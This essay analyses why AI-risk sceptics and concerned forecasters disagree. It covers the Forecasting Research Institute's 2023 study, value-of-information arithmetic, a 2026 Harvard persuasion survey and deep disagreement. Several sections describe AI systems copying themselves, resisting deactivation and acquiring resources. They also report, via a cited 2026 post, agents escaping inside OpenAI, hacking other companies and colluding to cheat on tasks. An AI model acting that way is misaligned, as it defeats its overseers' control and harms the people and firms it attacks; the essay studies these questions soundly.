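The burden of proof matters only while the evidence is inconclusive. In some disputes about AI, it won't be inconclusive for long, because new figures on jobs, capabilities and accidents come out every month. Other disputes may last until a catastrophe happens, or until people have lived safely alongside superintelligent systems for years. One way to tell the two kinds apart is to ask both sides in advance what they would conclude from a particular finding.

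### What a finding is worth

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, uses two measures of how good a crux is. Value of information is how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their own probability for the main issue. Value of discrimination is how much the answer should reduce the disagreement between two people.

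Suppose the finding would be a test showing that an AI system can copy itself and resist shutdown. Two people, A and B, give these invented figures:

| | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| Chance that the finding appears | 30% | 5% | |
| Risk if it appears | 35% | 5% | 30 points |
| Risk if it doesn't | 13.6% | 0.8% | 12.8 points |

Each person's two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the present one. For A, 0.30 × 35% + 0.70 × 13.6% = 20%. Someone who expected to end up more worried on average would already have a reason to be more worried.

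If the finding appears, both people become more worried and the gap between their estimates grows from 19 points to 30. If it doesn't, the gap shrinks to 12.8. Both people expect the gap to shrink on average. A's expected gap is 0.30 × 30 + 0.70 × 12.8, or about 18 points, and B's is 0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 12.8, or about 14. Each expects their own estimate to stay the same on average and the other person's to move closer. A expects B's estimate to rise to an average of about 2%, while B expects A's to fall to about 15%.

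The formula for value of information is:

VOI = P(C) × D(C) + P(not C) × D(not C)

Here C is the finding, and D is how far the person's estimate would move in each case. To measure that distance, the institute compares the old probability p with the new one p′ on a logarithmic scale:

D = p′ × log(p′ / p) + (1 − p′) × log((1 − p′) / (1 − p))

It then divides the result by the most anyone could learn, which is what they would learn if an infallible oracle told them whether the catastrophe will happen. On this scale, the finding is worth 5.6% as much as the oracle's answer for A and 4.1% as much for B.

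To calculate value of discrimination, the institute combines the two people's chances of the finding into one, which for A and B is 13%. The average gap afterwards is 0.13 × 30 + 0.87 × 12.8, or about 15 points, 4 fewer than now. The institute does this on its logarithmic scale too. The value is negative when the answer is expected to leave the two people further apart.

Both measures concern beliefs, and a finding can change beliefs without changing what anyone wants to do. If A and B would each support an expensive treaty whenever the risk was above 10%, A would support it and B would oppose it with or without the finding. If their threshold were 3%, the finding would lead B to support the treaty too. So a government choosing which research to fund needs to know people's thresholds as well as how far their estimates would move.

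### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The 11 sceptics were nine "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were mostly AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field well. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped choose them.

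The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world's population below one million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than Bostrom's or Ord's, since a permanent dictatorship over billions of people would not count.

The participants debated online for eight weeks. Every fortnight, each of them also had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

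The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. The debate accounted for little of this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

The best crux was whether evaluators would find certain dangerous capabilities in AI systems by the end of 2030. For a typical pair, with estimates of 22.9% and 0.2%, learning the answer should close about 5% of the gap on average. As with A and B, a positive answer would push this pair further apart, to 30.3 points, while a negative one would narrow the gap to 19.2. Rosenberg and colleagues put the expected gap at 21.48 points, but they applied a percentage from the logarithmic scale to a gap in ordinary points. A plain weighted average gives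 21.7, an expected reduction of about one point.

The journal Risk Analysis published a version of the study in December 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Each group had only 11 people, so the ranking of most of the cruxes could easily be due to chance. Like the podcast study, the study compared people's forecasts of extinction, not the two camps.

### Four explanations for the gap

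The study provides moderate evidence against the idea that the two groups disagreed because they misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did. However, three concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics, one sceptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group, and some people on both sides felt misunderstood.

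Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much of the disagreement either. The questions that mattered most to the concerned group were mainly about alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Several commonly debated questions, including whether AI would soon speed up American economic growth, made no difference to the typical member of either group.

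The low values of information partly reflect arithmetic. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance that evidence will raise that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. People who are nearly certain will always expect to learn little. They may be wrong about that, so a low value doesn't prove that evidence couldn't change their minds.

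Expectations about the longer term explain more of the gap. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the median probability was 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics). But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics didn't expect this until 2450. The sceptics argued that important tasks would still need people, that robots would develop slowly, and that societies might choose not to use the most powerful systems widely.

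The institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in typical well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. The table gives the median chance that AI causes at least one of them.

| When | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

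Over the whole thousand years, the concerned group put the risk at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. (The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median.) Before 2100, the concerned group's estimate for this wider set of outcomes was less than five times the sceptics', whereas for existential catastrophe it was more than 160 times. The sceptics were slightly more worried about one outcome, that people would use AI to make life miserable by 2100, for example through a global surveillance state. They gave it a 4% chance, against 2% in the concerned group.

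This agreement is real but less useful for policy than it sounds, because a government deciding what to do this decade will act very differently if the danger is concentrated before 2100 than if most of it lies centuries away. But one sceptic thought that a 1% and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same response, since both were far too high. For someone with that view, the disagreement about probability may not matter.

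The last explanation is that the two groups disagree about how to reason. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave more weight to such arguments, and started from the fact that many species died out after more intelligent humans arrived. The sceptics also thought human extinction would require a long series of unlikely events, while the concerned group thought the same of human survival.

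Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study disputed this explanation. One said it can't be called a general difference in reasoning unless we know whether the concerned group also trusts long arguments on other subjects. If the group trusts them only about AI, that may be special pleading. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory, while someone who expects things to continue can point to the past. A third agreed but said that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people who have good forecasting records is a bad sign. All three points seem fair, and the study can't decide between them because it covered only one subject.

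The two groups differed in which people they trusted, much as they differed in which arguments they trusted. The institute asked what participants would conclude if at least three of five well-known alignment researchers halved their own estimates by 2030. This was among the most informative events on the list for the typical concerned participant, who would lower their estimate from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change theirs. Both groups thought the researchers probably wouldn't halve their estimates, so the most likely result is that the concerned group becomes slightly more worried and the sceptics' estimates stay the same.

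### The dangerous-capabilities question in late 2026

The study's best crux is whether METR, or a project with similar aims, will conclude by 31 December 2030 that the most advanced AI models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation when operating "in the wild". The evaluators must demonstrate these abilities in real conditions or close simulations. In 2023, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of a yes was 25%, and the sceptics' was 1%. A yes would raise the typical sceptic's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

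Events in 2026 made a yes look much more likely than the sceptics expected. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an anniversary post about the book of that name, Yudkowsky, So8res (Nate Soares) and Sabien (2026) write that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. They add that groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access. They belong to the existential-risk camp and chose these cases to support their argument, but the incidents bear directly on the part of the question about acquiring resources.

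The incidents don't fully answer the question. A yes requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities, and obtaining resources once doesn't show that a model could stop its developer from turning it off. Yudkowsky and colleagues themselves describe groups of agents that were wiped out and started again over the summer. METR, reviewing Anthropic's July models, attributed the low risk mainly to limited capabilities, which is also some evidence against a yes for that period.

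One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found the conditions confusing and thought they were much harder to meet under one interpretation than under the others. The most advanced models run on specialised hardware, so moving one to new servers would take a team of engineers. One sceptic in the study said that a model might only barely have all three abilities. If METR announced such a result, the two groups could agree that the answer was yes but still disagree about whether the result was alarming.

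Some concerned participants would find a yes answer mildly reassuring, because it would mean that evaluators had caught the danger in time. Others would conclude that dangerous systems were arriving sooner than they had thought. So people have to agree on what a finding would mean before it can settle a dispute.

The summer's events also bear on one of the sceptics' five most informative questions, whether developers would try to disable a system that had sought power and had cost them at least $10 million. The concerned group gave this a 30% chance and the sceptics 5%. Hacking on its own initiative counts as seeking power, and that has happened, but a judge would have to decide whether ending a group of agents' work amounts to disabling the system behind them.

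### How the near-term forecasts have fared

Forecasters on both sides have tended to underestimate how fast AI would improve. In the institute's 2022 tournament, specialists expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up found that both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress, with superforecasters giving only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that occurred.

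A harder mathematical question in the 2023 study was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture or any of the unsolved Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems. The sceptics gave this a median chance of 20%, compared with 10% for the concerned group.

Neither group expected such a breakthrough to change their minds much about existential risk. If AI solved one of these problems, the typical sceptic would put the risk at 0.12% instead of 0.10%. The typical concerned participant would put it at 20%, slightly lower than if AI failed. So a forecast about capabilities can be badly wrong without giving us much evidence about which side is right about extinction.

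The pattern of errors weakens one of the sceptics' arguments, that powerful AI will take much longer to arrive than enthusiasts think. It has much less bearing on whether such systems would acquire dangerous goals or whether killing everyone would still be difficult for them. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that most research on forecasting skill covers events less than two years away, and they leave open how much a good record up to 2030 should count towards a forecast for 2100.

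People don't always predict their own reactions correctly either. Concerned participants generally said that new AI policies would barely change their estimates, yet several lowered their estimates during the study because of the political response to GPT-4. The predictions also depended on how long people thought. The institute asked twice how estimates would change if AI caused two disasters, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes on the question, concerned participants said the disasters would raise their estimate to a median of 37%. After an hour, the median was 17%, lower than their estimate if no such disasters occurred.

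### What an hour of persuasion can do

The forecasters in the 2023 study had mostly made up their minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of a less experienced audience at Harvard. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then raised counterarguments with him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed the survey both before and after the event.

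The survey's respondents estimated the probability that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies develop it largely without outside interference. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people kept the same answer, 29 raised theirs and 6 lowered theirs.

| How much they already knew | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
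|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so the event itself seems to have caused the difference between them. The fall among experts comes from two people, so it is too uncertain to interpret. The rest of the pattern is clearer and fits the institute's study, where people who already knew the arguments hardly changed their views in eight weeks.

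The study had no control group that heard a talk on another subject or one arguing that the risk is low. People who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree with him, and they had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares was also one of the two researchers.

Kestin and Soares note that people who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident, which they interpret as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. But a persuasive argument would produce the same result whether or not it was sound. The audience received arguments, not new measurements of AI systems, so the change in opinion provides no evidence about the size of the risk. It does suggest that public opinion on extinction could shift quickly without new data.

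### Sorting the disputes

The table sorts the main disputes between the camps by what could settle them.

| What could settle it | Disputes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Data available now | Do headlines about extinction make people forget present harms? Do AI systems ever act against their operators' wishes? | Survey experiments and incident records |
| Data that will arrive in time | How many jobs will AI eliminate? Will its capabilities keep growing this fast? Will funders abandon work on present harms? | Employment figures, repeated tests and budgets |
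| Data that may arrive too late | Would systems more capable than people keep safe goals? Could people recover after losing control? | Experience with such systems |
| Agreement on words | Is a threat to one community "existential"? Is biased software a matter of "AI safety"? | Restating the claim without the word |
| Bargaining and voting | How large a chance of extinction justifies leaving an injustice without remedy? Who should set the pace of AI development, and who must prove what? | Negotiation, legislation and elections |

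Most of the root disagreements about extinction that Koçak and colleagues found are about causes and forecasts, which observation can in principle settle. But several of the most important ones belong in the third row, where the observation that would settle them might be the catastrophe itself.

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) argues for pausing AI development, mainly because he thinks nobody will resolve several basic disputes until it is too late to change course. He wants governments to act before then. Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at about 50%. That figure reflects these disputes, and he doesn't claim it is precise.

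The evidence may come late because people can only test the systems they have. In an interview that Reed summarised, Irving called the companies' plans for controlling superintelligent AI plausible, but said all the evidence for them comes from models still below human level in important respects. A method that works on those models might fail on one that understands the test better than its designers do. Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive within two or three years, which would leave little time to find out whether the methods still work, though he says it could take 10 to 20.

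A sceptic can reply that dangers usually become visible before they become critical, as several participants in the 2023 study argued. If AI improves gradually, each new model tests whether the methods that controlled the last one still work, and a run of failures would be a warning. That would move part of the dispute from the third row to the second. If AI improves suddenly, there may be no such warning. The speed of improvement therefore affects both how dangerous AI is and how much people can learn in time.

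The claim that evidence will come too late also needs limits, since anyone could make it about any imagined disaster. It is stronger when someone can explain why the evidence will be late and which earlier signs would count against the danger. The concerned forecasters at least partly met the second condition. They said their median estimate would fall to 2% if experts they chose accepted a theoretical solution to alignment, and by about two percentage points if none of METR's three dangerous capabilities had been found by 2030.

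Both camps can object to waiting for evidence, because it can arrive too late to prevent present harms as well as catastrophes. Correcting a biased hiring program after years of data collection doesn't help the women it has already rejected.

Bargaining and voting produce a decision without establishing who was right. If neither side has a majority, a legislature might fund audits for discrimination as well as research on loss of control, and each side could accept this while still thinking the other mistaken. But future generations can't take part in either procedure, and most national elections also exclude people in other countries who would bear the same risk.

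### Deep disagreement

In 1985 the philosopher Robert Fogelin described a kind of dispute that argument can't resolve. Ordinary arguments work because the two sides share many beliefs, including about what counts as a good reason. In a "deep disagreement" they lack this common ground, so neither side's reasons persuade the other. Fogelin stressed that the people involved may be unbiased, consistent and careful. One of his examples was abortion, where two people can agree on all the biology and still disagree about the moral status of a fetus.

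A dispute can be bitter and long without being deep. The forecasters remained far apart after eight weeks, but they shared more standards than that result suggests. Nearly all of them agreed on which answer to the dangerous-capabilities question would count more against the sceptics' view, and members of both groups knew that theoretical arguments and historical comparisons can each mislead. One sceptic would not automatically follow the alignment researchers if they changed their minds, but said it would depend on their reasons. Asking for reasons would be useless in what Fogelin calls a deep disagreement.

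The dispute over how much weight to give multi-step arguments is hard to settle with evidence. If one person thinks such arguments are good evidence about unprecedented events and another thinks they're almost worthless, another argument of the same kind won't help. They could look at how both ways of reasoning have performed on past predictions about new technologies, but they might disagree about which earlier cases resemble superintelligent AI, and so about whether the record is relevant. In that case, only warning signs from AI systems themselves would be likely to persuade them both.

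Some of the value disputes may be deeper, as Müller and Spielkamp's doubts about dialogue with longtermists suggest. If one person thinks a basic right can never give way to a calculation and another thinks every right rests on one, they have no neutral scale for comparing a wrongful arrest with a small chance of extinction. But few people hold either view in its pure form, so most can still argue about when a right should give way.

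Other philosophers have answered Fogelin that two people who reach this point can rationally respond by both suspending judgement. That may be good advice for two people, but it doesn't work for a government, because AI companies will go on training and selling their systems while officials decide.
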